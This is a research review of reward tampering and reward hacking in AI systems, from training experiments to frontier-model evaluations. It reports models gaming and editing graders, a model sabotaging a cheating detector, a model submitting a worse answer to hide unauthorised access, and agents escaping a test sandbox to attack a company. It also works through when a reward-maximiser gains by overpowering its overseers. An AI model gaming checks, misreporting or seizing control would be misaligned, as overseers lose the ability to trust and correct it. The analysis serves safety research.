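The o3 checkpoints increasingly acted on what they thought the grader rewarded, but the choices that Højmark and colleagues scored were picking a quotation mark or breaking a promise, and neither involved changing the grader. Breaking the promise wouldn't pass Turner's test for a reward optimizer either, because it was how the model finished the task, so the model didn't have to choose between reward and the task.

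Suppose the cleaning robot learns that the scoring program gives wet floors higher scores, and leaves the floor wet although the manager wants it dry. The robot has put the program's standard above the manager's, but it may still treat that standard as a fixed fact about its job. If it wants to meet the standard, editing the program would achieve nothing, just as moving the finishing line doesn't help someone who wants to run a marathon. If it wants the program to output a 1 by whatever means, editing the program would work well. A robot with either goal would leave the floor wet, and the experiments with synthetic documents would show the same gap for both.

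Even a model of the second kind may not want control very much. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that an AI which wanted a grader to score its behaviour highly would be easy to satisfy, because developers could have the grader give that score without updating the deployed model. An AI that already expects high scores gains little by seizing the grader, unless it also wants to make sure nobody can ever lower them.

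Training may also teach a model to satisfy graders long before it teaches it to interfere with them. Guessing what a grader will accept is useful in almost every training environment, whereas interfering with the grader helps only where the model can reach it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that some of the o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of attempts. Reading the script is useful even for just satisfying the grader, but a model that can open the file may also be able to edit it.

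## When the channel is within reach, do trained systems tamper with it?

The o3 checkpoints sometimes opened grading scripts, but Højmark and colleagues were measuring whose preferences the models followed, not whether they would change a score. Other researchers have let language models edit their reward code or grade their own answers, and have given small maze-solving agents a button that triggered part of their reward. Many of these learners tampered, but for different reasons, and the reason affects what we should expect from a more capable system.

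### From flattery to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment with language models, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then put the model in a mock-up of its own training code, where it could edit the function that computed its reward. They had never trained it on this task, so any tampering had to carry over from the easier exploits.

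The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A version that hadn't trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 attempts. At the trained model's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 137 cases, so chance can't explain the difference. Training the model not to exploit the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

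Those tasks were artificial, and the researchers had arranged them to lead towards tampering. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes much more realistic training than in 2024, using coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The researchers still chose tasks vulnerable to tricks that make a test program report success for code that doesn't work, and they told the model about these tricks before training it. The model learned to use them. Some of this was tampering, because the test program's output no longer showed whether the code worked.

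The model's misbehaviour also spread beyond the training tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the tool in 12 per cent of attempts. When they gave the model permission to use the tricks, a method called inoculation prompting, it still used them but misbehaved much less elsewhere. This suggests the model had learned something about what conduct was normal for it, as well as how to get reward.

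Højmark and colleagues cite both experiments when they warn that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process. The experiments show that training can lead a model to tamper, but they don't establish that it does so because it seeks reward.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a condition under which tampering always beats honest work. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a tampering action is always available and always brings a reward of 1, and that honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Tampering at every step is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Working for one step and then doing whatever is best is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

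1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

If the cleaning robot could type in its own score, and mopping earned it 0.5 per step, it would therefore forgo at least 0.5 in reward with each step of mopping. This is true for any planning horizon, because typing a score takes no preparation and the condition assumes that nobody ever takes the keyboard away. The horizon was decisive for the robot that needed 15 steps to cover the ceiling camera.

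The proof concerns the best policy, so Africa and Ting also tested whether real models would learn it. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and do single-digit arithmetic. They compared three versions of the training:

- In Control, an external measure of the answer's quality set the reward.
- In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
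- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

In Selfgrade, where Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Its self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and by about 0.55 in Honest, where inflating them gained nothing, so more than half the inflation occurred without the incentive. Some of that may not have been overconfidence, because the quality measure, ROUGE, counts how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

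The film reviews give a cleaner comparison because they have clear right answers. Inflation on them was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and zero or below in Honest.

In Selfgrade, the reward didn't depend on the answer, so training didn't favour good answers over bad ones. Llama's poor summaries therefore don't show that it preferred grading to working. Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Both models had to give a grade on every attempt, so the training algorithm, REINFORCE, could strengthen high grades that they first gave by chance, without either model having a plan to tamper.

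*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined both self-grading and direct tampering by training language models in four games, each with a loophole that nobody told them to use. In one game, a model could tamper with its score by changing the exposed field that held it. In another, it could game an automatic quality measure by copying text. In the third, it could overstate how likely its answers were to be correct, and in the fourth, it could limit its safe behavior to situations that looked like tests.

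The models often learned to use the loopholes. Sometimes their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only that would have missed the problem. Exploits learned in one game carried over to others only to a limited extent, which counts against the idea that easy exploits readily lead to tampering. But the exploits spread to student models trained to imitate a model that used them. In several cases, they also persisted more in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in the imitators.

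### A delusion box for language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in small grid worlds that other researchers designed in 2017 to study safety. One of these worlds contains a simple delusion box. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make them all look watered. The observed reward counts plants that look watered, and a hidden score counts those that really are.

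Four models played this game without any training on it. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, while GPT-4.1-mini had 10.7 and 3.6. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a smaller gap, with 7.8 and 3.8. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, so it apparently gained nothing from the bucket.

It is hard to tell whether the other three meant to fake anything. They earned far less observed reward than the roughly 55 available to an agent that made full use of the bucket. Their instructions described the available moves but not the goal or the reward, and they may have used the bucket without understanding it. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar misunderstanding in another of the worlds, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared to accept being switched off but had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

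They then trained smaller Qwen models in four of the other worlds to see the effect of reward. In one, a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows on its way around a track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, they earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. No model showed such a gap before training.

This was gaming rather than tampering. A reward maximiser that understood the track would have completed laps, which would have brought a higher observed reward than looping, about 50. The models found the loop immediately, and training reinforced that behaviour before they had ever tried a full lap.

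### The button that satisfies every need

The same kind of failure can produce tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small neural networks to find a key in a maze, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. An agent that finishes at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640, so a 17-step solution earns about 0.98. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so Metoyer added a second reward to help it do so.

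This second reward imitates hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the matching event reduces it. The agent's total drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which D falls, and over an episode of T steps these rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

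Since D can't be negative, nothing the agent does can raise the total above 0.75. Metoyer tested whether this cap makes the reward safe by adding a button that resets all three needs to zero.

The agents learned to solve the maze in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second maze, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and 0 of 20 with it. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the needs added, and 1 of 20 once the agent could also press the button. The extra reward was therefore very helpful until the agent could trigger it directly, which made it worse than no extra reward.

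#### Why the best policy still solves the maze

An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first maze and found that in every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 after discounting by pressing the button once or twice on the way to the goal. In a smaller maze, the best use of the button added only 0.012 or 0.048 to what the agent could earn without it, depending on how fast the needs grew. An ideal reward maximiser would therefore tamper briefly and then go to the goal.

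The trained agents earned only about 0.7. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in 14 to 17 per cent. They wandered for nearly all of the 640 steps.

The trained agents didn't press the button compulsively either. A random agent would press it on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 or 10 per cent where needs grew slowly, and on 19 or 27 per cent where needs grew faster. Overall, their choices were close to random. Metoyer concludes that it is safer to say the algorithm failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

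He suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and probably earns it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The agent reached the goal at least once in all but one of the 80 runs, but the reward for doing so may have been lost among the frequent small rewards from the button. The button mostly prevented agents from learning the task, rather than causing them to abandon it after learning it. Of the 77 runs in which the agent reached the goal and later failed, only seven showed signs that it had partly learned to get there and then lost the skill.

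#### A price on tampering

In one setting, Metoyer charged the agents for each press:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the maze | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

In the smaller maze, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The trained agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. All 20 runs succeeded at 0.1, which surprised Metoyer, who had recorded a prediction that only 3 would. The result is encouraging for designers, but they can penalize tampering only if they know where the button is and can tell when the agent presses it.

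All the runs used one training algorithm, nearly the same settings and two small mazes, so other learners might not fail in this way. But the experiment shows that tampering need not be a sign of capability, since a better learner would have pressed the button once or twice and solved the maze. In Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, however, a better learner would give itself full marks every time, because no honest answer could earn more. Improving the learner can therefore make tampering less or more common, depending on whether tampering earns more total reward than honest work.

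### What frontier models do to their tests

Developers don't deliberately give commercial models a button like Metoyer's, but evaluators keep catching these models interfering with tests. The research organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model obtained information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

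The cheating made METR's main measurement almost meaningless. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

Both of METR's examples are gaming. The model used improperly obtained answers but didn't tamper with the scoring. NIST, the US standards agency, has a separate category for this, "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information that the evaluation's designers didn't intend it to have.

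Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It did not tamper with the scoring, but it was thinking about how to hide its advantage.

Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of their apparent successes involved cheating. Many models searched the internet for published solutions or read the test system's answer files. This cheating, too, is mostly gaming. Stricter instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, which comes closer to the channel.

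*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an incident that comes closer still to tampering. The institute had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. The model targeted part of the system around the score, but this would count as tampering only if it was trying to change a result rather than read an answer, which would still be gaming.

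In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Deceiving the scorer could be input tampering or gaming, depending on the method, but either way the agents tried hard to get a score by means their operators hadn't allowed.

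Agents in a benchmark are not necessarily being trained, so they may receive no reward. These incidents therefore show what models will do to pass a test, perhaps because of habits learned in training. They are only indirect evidence about what models would do to a reward channel.

### Does the rate rise with capability?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The table gives some of the results, including several that Faisal reports.

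| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models in this table cheated least, and newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, although the uncertainty is large (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent). If capability alone drove cheating, the more capable models should generally have cheated more.

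However, the rates combine several kinds of behaviour. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, which did not involve seizing a reward channel, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could therefore have a low overall rate and still be relatively likely to tamper.

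AISI also found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, although every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. It concludes that training methods have a large effect. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempted, not what it could have done in ordinary use. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, which measured something else.

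The setting can matter more than the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. These agents were gaming automatic checks, but the results mean that a model's cheating rate when working alone could badly understate its rate in a team.

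Measured rates also depend on how thoroughly people check. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark, far below the rate Kouremetis found, though the two counted different things and examined different runs. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and so plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. The same approach could measure tampering separately from other cheating if some of the planted loopholes changed the score and others only revealed the answer.

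Tests with planted loopholes can't measure how often a model exploits loopholes that nobody has thought of, and more capable models may be better at both finding these and hiding what they did. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

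## When does seizing the channel pay, and what happens afterwards?

A learner that can tamper but might get caught has to weigh the gain against the risk. A reward maximiser should tamper when

p × (reward after success) + (1 − p) × (reward after getting caught) > reward from honest work

where p is the chance that the tampering succeeds. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 per step if it fools the ceiling camera for good, and 0 if the manager catches it and scraps it. The left side is then just p. A robot that earns 0.5 per step from honest mopping should tamper once its chance of success exceeds 50 per cent, and one that earns 0.9 should wait until it exceeds 90 per cent. (The delusion-box threshold comes from a similar bet, on whether the box exists.)

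The punishment matters as much as the risk of detection. If the manager only takes down the photograph and sends the robot back to work for a reward of 0.5 per step, the robot loses nothing by being caught, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

Greater capability affects both sides of the inequality. A more capable robot is better at hiding the photograph, which raises p, but it also mops better, which raises its honest reward. If an upgrade takes p from 0.3 to 0.8 and the honest reward from 0.5 to 0.9, the robot still expects more reward from mopping, although its chance of tampering successfully has more than doubled. If the next upgrade takes them to 0.97 and 0.95, it expects more from tampering. On an easy job, the honest reward can get so close to 1 that tampering can add almost nothing. On a job like curing a disease, the honest reward may stay near 0 for years, and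 then tampering can offer more expected reward even if it will probably fail.

Many tricks work only for a while. Suppose a trick brings a reward of 1 for k steps, after which the manager scraps the robot. Its discounted total is (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), compared with r/(1 − γ) for honest work at r per step, so the trick pays when

1 − γᵏ > r

With r = 0.5, the trick has to last 7 steps if the discount factor γ is 0.9, but 693 steps if γ is 0.999. A short-sighted robot will therefore try crude tricks that the manager soon notices. A far-sighted one has a reason to behave well until it can keep what it takes, so its early good behaviour is weak evidence about what it will do later.

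### The case for idleness

Suppose the robot succeeds, and nobody is coming to take the photograph down. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem" implies that it would then make little effort. He named the theorem after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids exertion. As stated in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Simulation #409 Dr. Joscha Bach*, the notes to a video interview, it holds that no superintelligent system will do anything "harder than hacking its own reward function".

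*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post that quotes an earlier version of the theorem from Twitter, calls the theorem tongue-in-cheek. The post interprets it as an answer to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. On this reading, the AI would foresee how much work that takes and make itself stop caring about paperclips. The post also cites a forerunner, Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever enough machine compares doing its task with getting out of it and picks whichever is easier. Some of Lem's machines pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

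*The Lebowski Theorem*, from a series of charitable readings of arguments against AI catastrophe, argues more seriously that an AI able to kill everyone in pursuit of its goal would have easier ways to get its reward. It could bribe somebody to change its source code, copy itself with an easier reward function, or fire gamma rays at the memory that holds its score. On this view, most misaligned AIs would wirehead without causing a catastrophe.

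The argument doesn't work against a paperclip maximiser whose goal really is paperclips. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent won't swap its goal for an easier one if it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goal. The argument applies better to a reward maximiser, but it assumes that the agent would avoid a task because it is harder. People avoid hard work because it tires them. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that it is unclear how anyone would build a dislike of spending energy into an agent that picks actions only to maximise reward. If a laborious plan has even a slightly higher expected reward than an easy one, a reward maximiser takes the laborious plan.

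Changing a score is also much easier than keeping it changed. The robot can tape up a photograph in a minute, but keeping it up for a century could be harder than any job the manager intended. If "hacking its own reward function" includes keeping the hack in place, Bach's theorem can be true of an agent that never stops working.

An agent that counts only its next few rewards might well be idle, but it probably wouldn't last, because the manager would see that the robot had stopped mopping and replace it. Bach himself said in 2021, in the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics*, that a very powerful AI need not want to stay in existence, but that the systems which do persist tend to "act as if they want to persist". So even if most tampering agents were idle, the ones still running later would be mainly those that had protected themselves.

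### When reward becomes survival

Ring and Orseau describe a case in which an optimal reinforcement learner does nothing except protect itself. In this case, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite the code. They compare the reinforcement learner with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

In this case, the environment can change the learner's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. As before, the box can falsify the reward and let everything else through. The learner also knows its environment completely.

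The optimal agent sets the box to show 1 while its code is intact, because anything less would be suboptimal. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so it equals the survival agent's utility. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions. The task the reward was meant to encourage no longer affects what the agent does.

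The proof is sound, but the case is extreme. A real agent could lose its reward with its code untouched, for example if the photograph fell down. A small change to its code might also leave it able to put the photograph back. Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning and expect learning agents to behave similarly, but they don't prove this.

Wanting only to survive can make an agent timid rather than violent. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After enough evidence of this, the agent never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. They also suggest that a goal-seeking agent might find somewhere safe to use its delusion box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Only eliminating threats is an obvious disaster for people, so we need to know how much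 an agent would gain by going beyond hiding.

### How much is a safer channel worth?

In the University of Oxford's account of his work, Cohen warns that the agent can always protect its sensors a little better by spending more energy, and that it always will. If the agent has glued a photograph of a smiling person over its camera, it might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. With those people gone, comets could still be a threat. In Cohen's example, the agent can raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ by building a defence against comets, so it builds one. People would like to use some of that energy to grow food, and Cohen expects them to lose the competition for it.

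*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* also describes an agent that neutralises every intelligent threat and then gives itself maximal reward for the rest of its life. The paper calls hijacking the reward "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose the agent has seized the channel and gets a reward of 1 per step, but at each step there is a chance h that it loses the channel for good. It still has the channel after t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so its expected discounted total is

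1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Now suppose it can cut h from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but only through one risky move, such as overpowering the manager. If the move fails, it gets nothing more. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of failure at which the move is still worth making.

| Discount factor γ | Total at h = 1% | Total at h = 0.1% | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
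|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 45% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 82% |

At γ = 0.9, the safer channel is worth only 8 per cent more, so the agent should attack the manager only if it is almost sure to win. At γ = 0.999, the safer channel is worth five and a half times as much, and the agent should attack even if it expects to lose four times out of five. All three agents have the same goal and are already achieving it, so the difference in danger comes entirely from the planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps in the first row and 1,000 in the last.

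Further improvements add less and less once h is much smaller than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, cutting h again, to 0.01 per cent, adds only 0.08, and no amount of protection can bring the total above 10. Cohen is still right that the agent gains something each time. Its reward per step can't go above 1, so it has no better use for the energy, and even a tiny gain justifies the work if the work doesn't reduce its reward.

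A small loss of reward can change that. Suppose cutting h from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent uses up 1 per cent of the agent's reward at every step. At γ = 0.9, its total falls slightly, from 9.91 to 9.89, so it stops building. At γ = 0.999, its total rises from 500 to 900, so it keeps building. Designers can't rely on the reward channel to impose such a penalty, because an agent that controls the channel can cancel the penalty. Metoyer's maze agents responded to a penalty for pressing the button, but they had no way to alter it.

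Building the fortress can also be risky. The comet defence improves the agent's chances by about one in a million, so it isn't worth building if doing so carries a greater risk that people will notice and switch the agent off. That risk deters the agent only while people can still fight back, since an agent that has already defeated everyone can build whatever it likes. But Cohen expects such an agent to be cautious about its own hardware, because once it is nearly certain of maximal reward forever, taking its computer apart to improve it is a gamble.

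### Agents that care about one episode

The classic reward-seeker cares only about its reward for the current task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, May 2026) argues that this system and most other fitness-seekers are less dangerous than an AI with a single long-term goal. Taking over anything within a few actions is hard. Two copies working on different tasks want different rewards, so one would report the other's tampering if that raised its own score. A reward-seeker also can't wait for a better opportunity, because its reward will be settled by the time one comes. Developers should therefore see clumsy attempts first, as the manager would with a robot whose trick needs to last only seven steps.

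How much protection this gives depends on how long the system thinks the episode is. Redwood Research contrasts a system told to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with many systems that each get a small part of that job and a small budget. The first has the time and the excuse to do something drastic. Developers might also lengthen the episode by accident. If they keep training a system on the work it does in deployment, and score each action by how much it contributes to the success of the whole deployment, the system may come to treat the deployment as one long episode. All its copies would then have a reason to cooperate.

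### Paying the agent to behave

Mallen also argues that developers could give many reward-seekers what they want while giving up almost nothing. In the inequality at the start of this section, this means raising the reward from honest work until tampering would add little. The proposal appears in an earlier post for Redwood Research, which compares reward-seeking to hunger. Hunger isn't a noble motive, but it is compatible with being a good person as long as there is food. Almost anyone who had to steal to eat would probably steal.

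Suppose a system wants a training update that uses a reward of 1, whether or not anyone ever uses the updated model. After each task, if developers hadn't caught the system undermining their control, they could compute the update, set the resulting model aside and keep using the old one. They would add a small bonus for good work. To find out how much is enough, they would offer the system a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the payment until it has no clear preference.

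If everything it wants is cheap, a system paid at this level shouldn't try to take over unless

chance of success > 0.99 × its credence that the developers will pay

If a system completely trusts its developers to pay, it needs a 99 per cent chance of success for seizing the channel to be worthwhile. If it thinks they are as likely to cheat as to pay, a 50 per cent chance is enough. Trust therefore matters as much as the payment, and it may be harder to provide, because developers control most of what a system believes and the system may know that.

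Finding out what a system wants is hard too. When Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity with a $5 bonus for doing the task well. The denials might have been true, or the model might have judged that admitting to such preferences would look bad.

Meeting an AI's easily satisfied preferences could also make matters worse if it has ambitious ones. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once it has its reward, the ambitious part largely decides what it does next, though it still risks losing that reward if it gets caught. A harmless AI might become lazy. If the prospect of reward kept it trying after its code had failed the tests ten times, a guaranteed reward could make it give up sooner.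 Mallen thinks a little extra training might fix this, but it could also teach the AI to want more.

The proposal depends on the agent having a short planning horizon. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step, but sees a 1 per cent chance each time that the developers will stop the rewards, is in the same position as the agents in the table. At γ = 0.9 it would nearly always keep the deal, but at γ = 0.999 it would break the deal for a one-in-five chance of a safer channel.

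Mallen doesn't think the method would work indefinitely, even for systems that care about only one episode. He has some doubts that such a modest goal would make a system take over the world. But a vastly superhuman system might be so sure of success that seizing its reward looked more reliable than depending on people, who are unpredictable and may be in the middle of a crisis. Systems that are easy for developers to satisfy are also easy for others to satisfy, so a rival company, or another AI with larger ambitions, could promise them reward in return for help. The promise would be believable because it would be so easy to keep.

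A system's horizon may also lengthen, since the system can revise its motives after training. Redwood Research points out that this might need to happen in only one copy, because a copy with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit the others.
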